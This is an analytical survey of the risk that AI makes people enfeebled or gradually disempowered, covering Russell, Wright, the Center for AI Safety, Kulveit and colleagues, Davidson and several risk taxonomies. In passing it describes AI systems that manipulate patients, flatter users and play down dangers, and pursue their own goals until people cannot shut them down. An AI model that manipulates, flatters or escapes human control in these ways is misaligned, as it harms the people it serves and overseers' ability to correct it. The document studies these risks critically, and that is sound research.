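A machine could also miss the preference from the start. Russell warns that if designers leave a true preference out of the possibilities a machine considers, it may become certain of something false. In his example, Robbie the robot assumes that Harriet values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents. She values it at 12 cents, so Robbie gradually becomes convinced that she values it at 25. A machine that could represent its users' wish for comfort and safety, but not their wish to do things for themselves, might go wrong in the same way. Russell advises designers never to rule out a possible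 preference in advance, though he admits that this is difficult in practice.

Russell told Wiblin that he was no expert on social dynamics and that "I don't have a solution for the enfeeblement problem." His more recent warnings have concentrated on other dangers. At an AI summit in February 2026, he spoke of AI systems taking control, with human civilization as "collateral damage," according to The Jakarta Post's *AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* (2026). Gairola's *Stuart Russell Says AI Could Turn Humans 'Into Less Than A Human Being'* (2026), a report from the same week, has a headline that sounds closer to enfeeblement, but the article opens with the race between AI companies. Russell believes the companies' chief executives understand the danger and feel trapped by pressure from investors.

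### Wright's objection

In *Humanity Compatible* (2023), the philosopher Ava Thomas Wright argues that a machine might fail to respect people even if it satisfied their preferences. Wright welcomes Russell's idea of a machine that is uncertain what people want, but thinks his account of human choice is wrong. Russell treats people's behaviour as an attempt to reach the future life they most prefer. Immanuel Kant held that people can also act because something is right, for example by keeping an important promise. He called this capacity our "humanity", and Wright regards it as the foundation of moral and legal rights.

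Wright illustrates the difference with a patient who refuses a treatment because it will hurt, despite knowing that it would be best overall. A preference-satisfying machine might conclude that the patient really wants the treatment and force or manipulate them into it. If the patient had a strong preference against manipulation, the machine would at best treat them like a child who won't take her medicine. A Kantian machine would also assume that the patient wants to be well, but not that they had therefore chosen the treatment. It would respect the refusal and then try to help with the fear.

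Both machines might talk kindly to a frightened patient, but for the preference-satisfying one, the patient's consent would matter only because it leads to the treatment. Wright objects that this machine treats rational choice merely as a means, even though the end is the patient's own good. Wright fears that powerful machines that treat people this way could, over time, turn them into "happy animals". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more broadly against treating preferences as basic. One of several difficulties it raises is that preferences change.

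Wright overstates one part of the case by claiming that an economic account can explain the refusal only as a mistake that better information would correct. Russell can explain it differently because he separates what people do from what they prefer. He told 80,000 Hours that people are making much of the Earth uninhabitable by burning fossil fuels, although they don't prefer that result. He could similarly say that fear keeps the patient from acting on a preference. But this explanation also gives the machine grounds for setting the refusal aside, which is what worries Wright.

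Russell's reply about autonomy answers part of the objection. If the patient cares about making their own medical decisions, the machine has to count that as one of their preferences, and if they care a great deal, it might behave almost exactly as Wright would like. But it would still weigh the patient's right to decide against other benefits, so a large enough medical gain could outweigh it. The machine would also count that right only because the patient cares about it, whereas Wright's reason to respect people's choices applies whether or not they value having them. Russell's reply is therefore weakest for the people who are already most enfeebled, because someone who has come to prefer leaving every decision to the machine gives it no reason of this kind to hold back.

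Wright's machine might not prevent enfeeblement either. It puts respect for people's decisions first, and the grid operators could decide never to learn manual control. Kant thought people have a duty to develop their talents, but he considered it a duty to themselves, which nobody else may force them to fulfil. A Kantian machine could remind the operators of this duty and help them with whatever discouraged them from training. If they still refused, it would have to let them skip it.

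## How the Center for AI Safety places enfeeblement

Russell attributes enfeeblement mainly to laziness and short-sightedness, and he hopes a change of culture will prevent it. Hendrycks and his colleagues at the Center for AI Safety have come to blame competition between companies more. In the grid example, a company that kept its operators in practice would pay for staff and training that its rivals had given up, and it might lose business to them. If competition is the main cause, urging people to value their independence won't help much, because any company that took the advice would be at a disadvantage.

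### From a hazard to an outcome

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote their 2022 paper for machine-learning researchers and took much of its vocabulary from safety engineering. A hazard is a source of danger, such as toxic chemicals at a plant, and a failure mode is a way a system might fail. They list enfeeblement among eight "speculative hazards and failure modes" but don't say which are which.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's equation for risk suggests another way to classify enfeeblement. They multiply a hazard by people's exposure and vulnerability to it, then divide by people's ability to cope. The equation shows only that these factors interact and isn't meant for calculation. Enfeeblement seems to belong under ability to cope, because people who had lost their know-how would cope worse with a cyberattack, an epidemic or another disaster. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't make this connection, but it would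 bring them close to Critch and Krueger, who treat enfeeblement mainly as a condition that makes other catastrophes more likely.

The 2022 paper's remedies for enfeeblement are all technical. The first is value clarification, which means building AI that can do research in moral philosophy, so that AI systems can have better objectives. The second is building systems that weigh many goods, including autonomy and knowledge, when they make decisions. The third is power aversion, which means training AI systems not to gain more power than they need.

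Hendrycks and Mazeika give value clarification the lowest score for tractability in their rough ratings. Power aversion has a different problem because enfeebled people have given their power away, and a power-averse AI would have to refuse it, like Russell's machines that say no. Hendrycks and Mazeika also provide a worksheet for assessing safety methods, which includes a question about whether a method sacrifices economic usefulness. They doubt that a method highly sensitive to competitive pressure is viable "without firm regulations to require it". An AI that turned down work to keep people in practice would surely be highly sensitive to that pressure.

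A year later, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorted the risks by cause for a general audience. Its four categories are malicious use, the AI race, organizational risks (mostly accidents) and rogue AIs, meaning systems that people can't control. Deception and power-seeking, which were on the earlier list, still have their own subsections under rogue AIs. Enfeeblement gets one paragraph, which cites Russell, near the end of a discussion of the automated economy in the part on the race between companies.

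Treating enfeeblement as a result of the AI race changes what one would do about it. It had its own remedies when it was a separate entry on a list of hazards, but now it shares whatever remedies slow the race. The new placement also implies that enfeeblement happens because companies compete. People could presumably become just as helpless in a country where a single government-run AI did everything, and the four categories have no obvious place for that case. Elsewhere in the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues also treat enfeeblement as a source of risk, warning that people who had lost the skills to do an AI's work might be unable to shut the AI down if it became dangerous.

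Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), keeps the four categories. Its opening chapter, on catastrophic risks, has a section on the corporate AI race, but the word "enfeeblement" appears in no chapter or section heading, nor in the online edition's contents list. In the introduction, Hendrycks loosely matches the AI race to a chapter on collective action problems, whose main headings are game theory, cooperation, conflict and evolutionary pressures. The chapter on beneficial AI has sections on wellbeing and preferences, which matter for enfeeblement, but none on skill or dependence. Hendrycks also leaves "reduced social connection" to other writers, as one of several present harms they already cover well. The 2023 paper had included the loss of social skills in its account of human decline.

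The Center for AI Safety's web page on AI risks, as it stood in December 2025, shortens the 2023 account. Its section on the corporate race mentions enfeeblement twice, in a picture caption and in a sentence about the risk "as we cede control of civilization to AI". The summary at the top mentions only mass unemployment and dependence on AI systems. The page leaves out people's incentives to learn, so it doesn't explain how automation might enfeeble them.

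### How a race would end in lost know-how

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the process in their paragraph on enfeeblement and again in a short story called "Autonomous Economy". Together, these give the following steps:

1. AI systems do more and more jobs faster and more cheaply than people. Companies that keep human workers lose out, as a clothing company with manual looms would today.
2. AI systems make more of the decisions and deal more with one another. Business speeds up and becomes more complex until people can't follow it.
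3. Only AI can keep up, so people hand over more decisions, which speeds everything up again.
4. Nearly all intellectual work passes to AI, and eventually physical work does too.
5. People have little reason to acquire knowledge or skills, because much more capable systems take care of almost everything.
6. People lose their know-how and their understanding of how civilization works, and they become completely dependent on AI.

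The first step depends on competition. It also reduces people's leverage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines this loss across the economy, culture and the state.

The cause of the later steps is less clear. In the paragraph on enfeeblement, people may give up more and more functions "out of convenience", with no mention of rivals. In the story, people first let AI draft their emails for convenience, and competition then speeds up the change as companies automate whole departments to match one another.

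Steps 2 and 3 require competition as well as complexity. An AI that could run a complicated electricity market could presumably also help design a simpler one, or slow the existing one to a pace people could follow. Hendrycks and colleagues don't discuss why nobody would ask for this, but competition would explain it, because a company that slowed down alone would lose business to faster ones.

Convenience matters more in step 4. A household has no competitors, but it may still let AI handle taxes, travel and the children's homework because that is easier.

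Step 5 is Russell's argument about incentives, and an example that Hendrycks and colleagues use for another purpose counts against it. They point out that teams of people and computers used to play better chess than computers alone, but chess programs have improved so much that the human partner arguably no longer helps. They expect the same to happen in other kinds of work. Yet people still study chess, some for years, although a good program will beat them every time. Chess has tournaments and prizes, so it may be weak evidence about power engineering, but it does show that people can keep learning a skill after machines have made it useless for practical purposes.

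Competition alone could probably cause much of the enfeeblement. Even if everybody disliked relying on AI, companies under competitive pressure would stop hiring and training engineers, and a society can't run its own infrastructure without their kind of knowledge. Convenience alone might take longer, since no company would go bankrupt by waiting, but even a public monopoly with an excellent AI could let its training courses lapse. Competition therefore better explains why enfeeblement might come quickly and be hard to stop halfway than why it would happen at all.

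### What the proposed remedies could reach

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the corporate race to an arms race, in which each side acts sensibly and everyone ends up worse off. A grid company might see exactly where automation was leading and still have to automate to stay competitive. An engineer who kept up her manual skills in the evenings would find that no employer wanted them. If competition is the cause, the remedy has to bind everyone at once, because personal discipline puts the people and companies who show it at a disadvantage while the rest carry on as before.

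The paper proposes six measures against competitive pressures in general. It doesn't connect them individually to enfeeblement, so the last column here goes beyond the paper.

| Remedy | What it involves | Likely effect on enfeeblement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety regulation | Common standards that stop developers from cutting corners | Small, unless the standards also cover the skills of the people who use the systems |
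| Data documentation | Companies report and justify the data they train AI on | None |
| Human oversight | People check important decisions, and only people can decide to launch nuclear weapons | Direct, if the people who check understand what they are approving |
| AI for cyberdefence | AI helps to detect intruders and malicious software | None, or slightly harmful, since it may take over another skilled job |
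| International coordination | Countries agree on standards and verify that others keep to them | Indirect, because countries could afford to automate more slowly |
| Public control | Governments might develop general-purpose AI together, as they do physics at CERN | Indirect, because it reduces commercial pressure but leaves convenience |

Human oversight comes closest to addressing the loss of skill, because it keeps some people in the habit of making decisions. But Hendrycks and colleagues recommend it on the grounds that nobody understands the inner workings of AI systems and that the systems are not yet highly reliable. This reason would weaken as AI improved, which is also when people would be most tempted to stop practising. Oversight also fails if the overseers, like the operators in the imagined control room, press "accept" because they can no longer judge the advice.

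A recommendation from another part of the paper, meant to reduce the risk from rogue AIs, would do more. Hendrycks and colleagues say that companies should not deploy AI where shutting it down would be extremely costly or infeasible, such as in critical infrastructure. That rule would have kept the AI from running the grid, or at least required the company to keep people who could take over. The Center's web page makes a weaker recommendation, that AI should not oversee critical infrastructure "unless proven safe". An AI that passed this test could run the grid for twenty years without a fault, and the operators would still lose their skills as they do in the example.

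None of the six measures involves teaching people or giving them practice. The paper's ideal future includes a more useful step, several years of testing, monitoring and "societal integration" before developers start work on the next generation of AI. That pace would give a society time to notice that its engineers were getting worse, though someone would still have to measure their skills and act on the results.

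### Flourishing and control

Hendrycks and colleagues end their paragraph on enfeeblement with a sentence objecting that humanity would not be flourishing and would no longer be in effective control. Either problem could occur without the other. A happy child may be flourishing while controlling very little, and people who govern themselves can still be miserable.

Whether enfeebled people would flourish depends on what wellbeing is. Hendrycks's textbook distinguishes three theories, in which wellbeing is a balance of pleasure over pain, getting what one prefers, or having certain objective goods. On the first theory, contented passengers on Russell's endless cruise could be doing very well. They could also be doing well on the second, if their preferences had adapted to life on board.

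The complaint is much stronger on the third theory. Hendrycks and Mazeika list pleasure, autonomy, the exercise of reason, knowledge, friendship and love among the things that people have considered good in themselves. Enfeebled people would have much less autonomy and knowledge, and probably fewer occasions to reason about anything important. They might still have friendship and love. In "Autonomous Economy" they lose much of these too, because AI companions are easier company than other people and require no compromise. But that is a separate prediction and needs its own evidence, since people who no longer had to work or study might just as well spend more time with their friends.

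The complaint about control doesn't depend on any theory of wellbeing. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI systems that run energy grids and hold a great deal of knowledge that nobody has written down. People who lacked the skills to replace these systems couldn't realistically switch them off. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the systems to the internet, which is also too important to turn off. But enough people still understand the internet for legislators to regulate it and engineers to redesign parts of it. The complaint about control therefore holds only if people also lose the ability to judge what the AI does, for example, if nobody can tell the grid's regulator whether a rationing plan is good.

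Hendrycks and colleagues say enfeeblement is an existential risk. Whether it is depends on whether humanity could recover, and control also matters more than flourishing for that. People who had stopped flourishing but could still direct their institutions might decide to change course, while people without control would need the AI systems to help them.

In "Autonomous Economy", competition favours selfish AI systems, which eventually pursue their own goals with catastrophic results for people. The authors say dependence on AI would be intractable to reverse even before that happens, but they don't consider what people could do if the AI systems they depended on wanted them to recover.

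## Gradual disempowerment and the loss of human leverage

Gradual disempowerment, the subject of a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. No AI system has to rebel or plot to take power, and nobody has to become less skilled. An engineer can lose her influence over a power company while she still knows how to run a grid, if the company finds a machine that does her job well enough. In *Position*, their version of the paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) class the society-wide loss of influence as an existential risk.

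The idea has a precedent in *ARCHES*, where Critch and Krueger describe economic displacement, people's loss of bargaining power over autonomous companies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Krueger and their colleagues extend the reasoning to culture and government. They also think the problem begins well before the economy can run entirely without people.

### Why institutions have served people

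Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that governments, markets and other large institutions mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because institutions can't function without them. A government that wants a full treasury and a strong army has to keep its people healthy, educated and fairly willing to cooperate, even if its ministers care nothing for them. Butler similarly expected machines to treat people kindly as long as the machines needed people to feed and mend them.

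Society's need for human work gives people a protection that nobody planned, and it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI can do the work, that protection weakens, and voting and consumer choice may weaken too. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions already reward some harmful behaviour, and that AI may respond to those rewards more effectively than people do. A clerk who thinks a rule is cruel can apply it slowly or ignore violations, but software probably won't.

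Historically, being needed has protected people less than this account suggests. Slave plantations needed workers as much as factories did, and their owners used violence to make them work. An institution that needs people has a reason to keep them alive and working, but that need alone doesn't give it a reason to respect them. People have leverage only if they can also withhold what the institution needs and bear the consequences.

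### The economy

Most people get their income from work, and companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does more of the work, a smaller share of all income goes to wages, and companies have less reason to cater to households. People might become richer in absolute terms and still have less say in what the economy produces, because their share of total spending would have shrunk.

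Kulveit and colleagues also consider a worse outcome, in which people can no longer afford to live. This could happen even in a booming economy if AI companies and households competed for the same land and energy. Suppose, as an invented example, that a family's income rises by 2 per cent a year while companies seeking data centre sites push rents up by 10 per cent a year. If rent takes a third of the family's income at the start, it takes all of it by the fifteenth year. Landowners gain from this, so it is a disaster for tenants but not for humanity as a whole unless people also stop owning the land or lose control of what they own.

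*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models only the economic part of this argument, using a flowchart in which AI becomes capable, companies use it widely, people lose economically viable jobs, and they can no longer pay for basic needs. It classes the process as unintentional because many systems are involved and no single event is decisive. It concludes that much of the protection has to come late in the chain, by making sure people's needs are met. That is sensible advice for a government that wants to help, but the larger argument is about whether governments would still want to help.

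### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as evolving, because people copy some ideas and drop others. In the past, an idea that ruined its followers tended to spread less, because they were less able to pass it on. AI systems that write the news, make films and keep people company could continue spreading an idea even if it harmed the people who believed it.

Tom Davidson accepts this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes that criticizes most of the rest of the paper, but he doubts that it leads to disempowerment. Even if AI produces nearly all culture, he argues, people will decide what sells as long as they have the money. He also expects a natural correction, in which people who fill their lives with harmful entertainment visibly do badly and lose status, and others copy the people who are flourishing.

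The authors reply that Davidson's argument treats people's tastes as fixed, when culture largely forms them, so whoever produces most of the culture will shape what people ask for. They note that anonymous social-media accounts, run by people with hardly any money, already influence what some of the richest people in the world believe. The correction Davidson expects also works only if the damage shows up quickly and people can trace it to its cause. Smoking spread for decades among admired and successful people before its effects were plain. His argument fits entertainment that makes people miserable within a year better than it fits a slow change in what they think is worth doing.

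### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that no longer needs its people to a rentier state, which lives on income from oil or other natural resources and so depends less on its citizens' work. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would have less to gain from educating people or listening to them. If its police and soldiers were also automated, it would not have to worry about them refusing orders.

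Oil wealth does not always have this effect. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that institutions people build while they still have leverage can outlast some of the conditions that produced them. Rich democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who have no labour to withhold but do vote. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and Norway still needs its citizens for almost everything except oil revenue. Neither case shows how a democracy would treat its citizens if it needed none of them.

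### How one loss speeds the others

People losing influence in the economy might try to protect it through politics, for example with a law requiring companies to keep human staff. The companies would have reason to fight that law, and automation would give them more money to do so. They could pay for lobbying and for AI-made media that presented human staff as slow and unsafe. If the law failed, more workers would lose their wages, unions would have fewer members, and the next law would be harder to pass. Kulveit and colleagues think such connections explain why people might fail to stop their loss of influence even after noticing it.

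The same connections could also keep the system stable. Voters with influence can protect wages, and people with wages can support newspapers and parties that represent them. For these connections to drive a decline instead, something has to disrupt the present state. In the paper, that disruption is AI becoming cheaper or better than people in all three areas within a fairly short time. If AI replaced workers quickly but left politics mostly in human hands for a generation, voters would have a much better chance of responding.

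### Skilled people whom nobody needs

Lost leverage and lost competence are easy to confuse because they will often occur together. Suppose the grid company in the earlier example keeps its operators in practice by having them run part of the network by hand for a week every month, and any of them could restart it after a blackout. The AI still runs it better, and the company has a second AI in reserve. If the operators walk out, the power stays on, so walking out gives them no leverage even though they are still competent.

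These operators have lost their leverage but none of their skill, so people can lose leverage well before they lose skill, or without losing skill at all. Their skill would help them regain influence only if they had something to use it on, such as power lines and fuel of their own. The authors have used an analogy in which monkeys live in a forest beside a human city. Some people represent the monkeys honestly, but most of the city is busy with its own growth. The monkeys can climb and forage as well as ever, but they eventually have to sell the forest and then can't afford the rent.

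Losing leverage can lead to losing skill because employers stop paying for training they don't need. The company in the example could end the practice weeks at any time, and the operators would have no leverage to prevent it. The loss of skill is likely but not inevitable, since people may still keep up a skill because they enjoy it or because the law requires it.

Human skills can also decline before AI overtakes them. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment," in which people and companies stop investing in human abilities because they expect AI to surpass them. A student who thinks that AI will do an engineer's job in ten years has little reason to spend six years qualifying for it. Engineers could then become scarce while companies still needed them. The remaining engineers would be hard to replace, which would give them more leverage for a time, but their high wages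 would give companies another reason to automate.

### An heir who understands nothing

Now suppose a woman inherits half of the grid company. She can't read a balance sheet and doesn't know how electricity gets to her house. She has leverage without competence, because the company needs her consent to sell a power station or replace the board, and a court will enforce her rights if the company ignores her. Plenty of people have lived comfortably in her position, which shows that ignorance alone does not make people lose their influence.

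Davidson's main economic objection to the paper is in effect that humanity could live like this heir. If human labour becomes worthless and AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, developers can quickly make more of them, and competition might keep their wages near the cost of running the machines. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. Davidson admits that only a small fraction of people own much capital. He expects power to concentrate in that group, which would be terrible for everyone else but would not disempower humanity as a whole.

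One of the authors' several answers, taken from an essay by Beren Millidge, is that people can't easily own a fair share of a radically changing economy, because much of the new wealth will be in companies that did not exist when they invested. Securities rules in the United States and Canada, for example, kept most people from buying shares in the leading AI companies while those companies were private. This is a good reason to think that most people would fall behind, but a weaker reason to think that AI systems would get ahead of human investors, because the same rules restrict AI systems too. It therefore mostly supports Davidson's prediction.

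The paper's argument about enforcement is stronger. Property is worth something only while the state protects it, and that protection matters more to people who can't earn a wage. A pensioner who loses his pension may go hungry because he can't start again, as a worker who loses her savings can. The heir would also depend entirely on a government that didn't need her for anything.

*Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether formal ownership guarantees control. British customs officers once collected money for the king to spend. They still collect it in his name, but he now has very little say in how the government uses it. The example works less well as a warning about unnoticed decline, because the monarchy lost power partly through open conflict, in which Parliament's supporters beheaded one king and drove out another.

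Competence still matters here because it affects whether the heir keeps what she owns. If she can't tell good management from bad, her trustees can run the company for their own benefit. An heir today can hire an honest accountant to check on them. But in a society made up entirely of such heirs, no human accountant or judge could tell whether the machines were managing the estates well.

Joshua Krook's *When Autonomy Breaks* describes a more direct route from incompetence to lost influence. In a conservatorship, a court decides that someone can't manage their own affairs and appoints a guardian to do it for them. They may still own their property, but they no longer control it. Krook imagines an AI far more intelligent than people putting all of humanity in this position. Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, he assumes that the AI really acts in humanity's best interests.

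In Krook's account, people hand over decisions because the machine makes better ones, then lose the ability to decide through lack of practice. Institutions then begin to resist human decisions, which are slower and worse by comparison. Each step makes the next more reasonable. Lost competence contributes to disempowerment here, the reverse of what happened with the skilled operators.

Krook holds that no reward can make up for a loss of autonomy, but also that it will become illogical for people to make their own decisions and get worse results. These assumptions are hard to reconcile, because if autonomy is worth more than any reward, it is logical to accept worse results to keep it. His argument works better as a prediction about what people will do, and he does say that they give up liberty too readily for convenience.

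The comparison with conservatorship is also loose. Courts appoint guardians for people who can't manage their own affairs, and don't appoint one for a competent adult just because somebody else would manage better. An AI that outperformed everyone would not by itself make anyone a candidate for guardianship, but losing the ability to run their own lives would. Krook's scenario therefore requires either fairly early deskilling or a change in the legal standard.

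### Would honest advisers warn people in time?

Davidson finds it hard to see how the people at the top could lose power if AI is aligned. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people control them. These people could ask truthful AI assistants where events were heading. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain because anyone who cheats can expect the others to retaliate. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

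He also thinks the slow pace is an advantage. A sudden AI takeover might leave no time to react, but people could watch gradual disempowerment happen, learn how it works and use powerful AI to respond.

The argument for gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on people being uninformed. On this view, a ministry's AI would probably serve the ministry, and the minister may have less control over it than Davidson assumes. Some leaders would probably also knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a long life of wealth and power in return for leaving everything to their AI afterwards. Leaders who refused might fall behind those who accepted. Even if they all wanted to cooperate, they would have to agree on how to divide the gains, and there may be no obviously fair way to do that.

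Much depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder when everyone has a brilliant AI adviser. Rival states in an arms race might use AI diplomats to reach a treaty that human diplomats would have missed. The AI diplomats might also race to make irreversible threats, or the weaker state might refuse a complicated treaty for fear of a trap. The authors admit they don't know which is more likely. Davidson is confident that cooperation would be easy, but this is also a guess because nobody has yet had such advisers.

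Davidson constructs the most convincing version of the paper's scenario that he can, and finds it more persuasive than he had expected. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of others that adapt their products for particular customers. The AI systems don't seek power, but they are somewhat misaligned. Honest AI advisers are available, but most people come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down the dangers, and companies supply what people prefer. A sensible minority wants the truth, but others dismiss its warnings as snobbery. The people who see the problem most clearly also start fewer AI companies, because they disapprove of the business, and so they lose influence.

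### Whether people would resist

The mechanism also requires that people fail to organize against it throughout. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He says that Kulveit and colleagues count only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out protest, political conflict and changes in what people think AI is for, all of which would slow the process. In his view, people respond to new technology according to how they interpret it, so fear of advanced AI could cause a social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity," before the AI arrives.

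Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, and their account of how one loss speeds the others is meant to explain why it might fail. But Jedlička is right that they say much less about who would resist and when. Timing matters because a strike works only while employers need the strikers. Workers could still halt the economy after AI had replaced a tenth of them, but not after it had replaced nine-tenths. A society that expected to lose its leverage could use what it had left to obtain legal protections or a share in the ownership of AI. Jedlička's point about anticipation therefore makes resistance more plausible at the early stage, when it is most likely to succeed.

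Anticipation can also do harm. Jedlička's own example is a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is about to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Students who abandon engineering because they expect it to become useless are doing something similar. Jedlička also lists emotional attachment to AI and societies' tendency to get locked into a path as mechanisms that could redirect events. Both might make people less likely to resist. His paper shows that the future could unfold in more ways than the gradual scenarios suggest, but it does not estimate how likely any of them is.

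### When people cannot take the work back

Handing work to AI becomes permanent disempowerment only if people can't reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this condition explicit in a sequence where people transfer important authority to AI, gradually lose their ability to direct events, and then lose every realistic means of restoring it. Delegation alone proves only the first step, because people may still have the right to decide, an alternative to the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The paper argues that each step needs its own evidence, and it doesn't estimate how likely the whole sequence is. It also notes that people could lose all these means while remaining alive and prosperous.

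Under this test, a right on paper may count for very little. The heir could order the grid company to switch off its AI, and the company would have to obey, but if nobody else could run the grid she would be ordering a blackout. The skilled operators could take over tomorrow but can't make the company let them. Either might still recover with outside help. The heir could pay to have people trained over several years, if anyone or anything could still teach them, and the operators could look for a government willing to force the company to let them take over. People who had lost both leverage and competence would have to persuade the AI, or whoever controlled it, to give them back a job they could no longer do.

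## Overreliance and loss of agency in AI risk taxonomies

A risk taxonomy sorts the harms AI may cause into named categories. Companies and regulators can use taxonomies as checklists, so they may easily overlook a danger that has no category of its own. A few taxonomies list enfeeblement separately, others combine it with overreliance (misplaced trust in AI), and some leave it out. The classification matters because more reliable AI should eventually reduce overreliance but may make enfeeblement worse.

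### A disaster or a cause of disasters

Critch and Krueger sort risks by how directly each would lead to human extinction. Every Tier 1 risk involves the deployment of an AI system whose effects people can neither stop nor survive. Several groups might jointly build such a system with nobody in charge, or its developers might not realize how powerful or misaligned it is. It might also be released against their wishes, or they might release it deliberately. Tier 2 covers social conditions that make such deployments more likely. Human enfeeblement is Type 2c, alongside unsafe development races, economic displacement and poor discussion of the risks.

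Critch and Krueger think enfeeblement could make every kind of Tier 1 event more likely except deliberate release. Poor judgement does lead to mistakes more often than to malice, but enfeeblement could make deliberate release more likely too. One of their examples of deliberate release is a developer who gives in to "morally confusing arguments", perhaps produced by an AI, and people who had stopped reasoning for themselves would presumably be easier to confuse.

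Another of Critch and Krueger's cases connects enfeeblement to extinction more directly than its place in Tier 2 suggests. People might survive an AI system's effects when they first deploy it but not later, even if the system stays the same, because they have become less able to control it. Their example is a conflict that destroys resources and cooperation, but a gradual loss of skill could have the same effect. In the imagined control room, the operators might be unable to run the grid without the AI after twenty years, even if the AI is no more dangerous than it was in the first.

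*The AI Risk Spectrum* treats enfeeblement as a distinct risk. It divides AI risks by cause into misuse by people, misalignment of AI systems, and systemic risks, which arise from how AI fits into society. Enfeeblement is one of five systemic risks that build up gradually. The others are mass unemployment, concentration of power, erosion of shared knowledge, and value lock-in, in which today's values become too entrenched to change. None of the five requires any single AI system to behave badly.

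The paper also ranks risks by severity. A catastrophic risk affects roughly a tenth of the world's population or more but, unlike an existential risk, allows humanity to recover. The paper doesn't specify a level when it discusses enfeeblement, but it describes a point at which reversal becomes "practically impossible", which suggests an existential risk. Its main example of lost ability, the decline in people's spatial reasoning from navigating by GPS, is much milder. Much more evidence would be needed to show that a whole society could pass a point of no return.

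The paper lists loss of purpose separately as "ikigai risks", from a Japanese word for what makes life worth living. In this scenario, people are safe and comfortable, but AI does everything meaningful better than they can. Russell discusses lost purpose and lost competence together. Separating them makes sense for someone who can still do her job but no longer sees the point, though a society of such people might soon lose its competence too.

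The paper is part of a textbook from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), whose online version treats the subject differently. CeSIA's *Systemic Risks* has only a short paragraph on "disempowerment and enfeeblement", under automation. It also describes enfeeblement as a possible cause of another risk, a decline in society's collective ability to understand the world and respond to threats, which is close to Critch and Krueger's view. Enfeeblement can be both a harm and a cause of other harms.

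### How many taxonomies include it

*The AI Risk Repository*, by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues at MIT and other institutions (2026), collects the risks listed in existing taxonomies and fits them into one scheme. The researchers found 17,288 articles and reports through searches and initial consultations with experts. They screened 7,945 with the help of machine-learning software, and 43 qualified. Later recommendations, up to December 2025, added 31 more. From these 74 documents they extracted 1,725 risks.

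They sorted the risks by starting with a taxonomy of harms from language models, by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, and revising it until every relevant risk had a place. The result has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The domain called human-computer interaction has two:

- *Overreliance and unsafe use (5.1).* People trust AI beyond its actual capabilities, treat it as if it were human, or become dependent on it. For example, someone in a mental health crisis might ask a chatbot for therapy and get destructive advice.
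- *Loss of human agency and autonomy (5.2).* People delegate important decisions to AI, or AI makes decisions that reduce their control. They may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape their own lives, or become "cognitively enfeebled".

Subdomain 5.1 contains 4 per cent of the classified risks (about 60), and 33 per cent of the documents include at least one of them. Subdomain 5.2 contains 3 per cent (about 45), and 34 per cent of the documents include at least one. By comparison, 49 per cent of the documents include a risk from AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes.

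The overreliance and loss of agency subdomains are about equally common, but they mostly appear in different documents. Of the 38 documents with a risk in either, 13 have only overreliance, 14 have only loss of agency, and 11 have both. This suggests that they are separate concerns. The evidence is not conclusive, because a single reviewer classified each risk and had to choose the most relevant subdomain, even for a risk that mentioned both.

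The figures also depend on how writers divide up their subject. The repository records the categories and subcategories in each document, so it can miss a risk that is discussed only as part of a broader one. For example, the 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues has a paragraph on enfeeblement but no entry in either subdomain. Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 list, which names enfeeblement separately, has an entry under 5.2. Critch and Krueger's paper is not among the 74 documents. The number of taxonomies that list a risk is a poor guide to its importance, and Slattery and colleagues did not try to measure likelihood or severity.

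Slattery and colleagues recorded what each document presented as the cause. For overreliance, this was a human decision in 45 per cent of cases and an AI system's action in 23 per cent. The other 32 per cent involved an interaction between people and AI, or had no clear cause. For loss of agency, people were responsible in 26 per cent of cases and AI in 24 per cent, while 50 per cent involved an interaction or had no clear cause. Slattery and colleagues suggest that mixed results like these may mean that writers disagree about a risk or that it is more complex than others. Enfeeblement would probably produce mixed results even if everyone agreed about it, because it can come from many people's sensible decisions to use AI that works. But some of the descriptions may have been vague.

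### Lists for companies and governments

In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile of generative AI risks to help organizations manage them. One of its twelve risks, "human-AI configuration", covers overreliance, emotional entanglement with AI, automation bias (accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny), and distrust of AI that deserves trust. The category is therefore mainly about trusting AI too much or too little. Someone who trusted an excellent AI as much as it deserved would have neither problem, even if they could no longer do anything without it. Slattery and colleagues accordingly place the NIST profile under overreliance but not under loss of agency.

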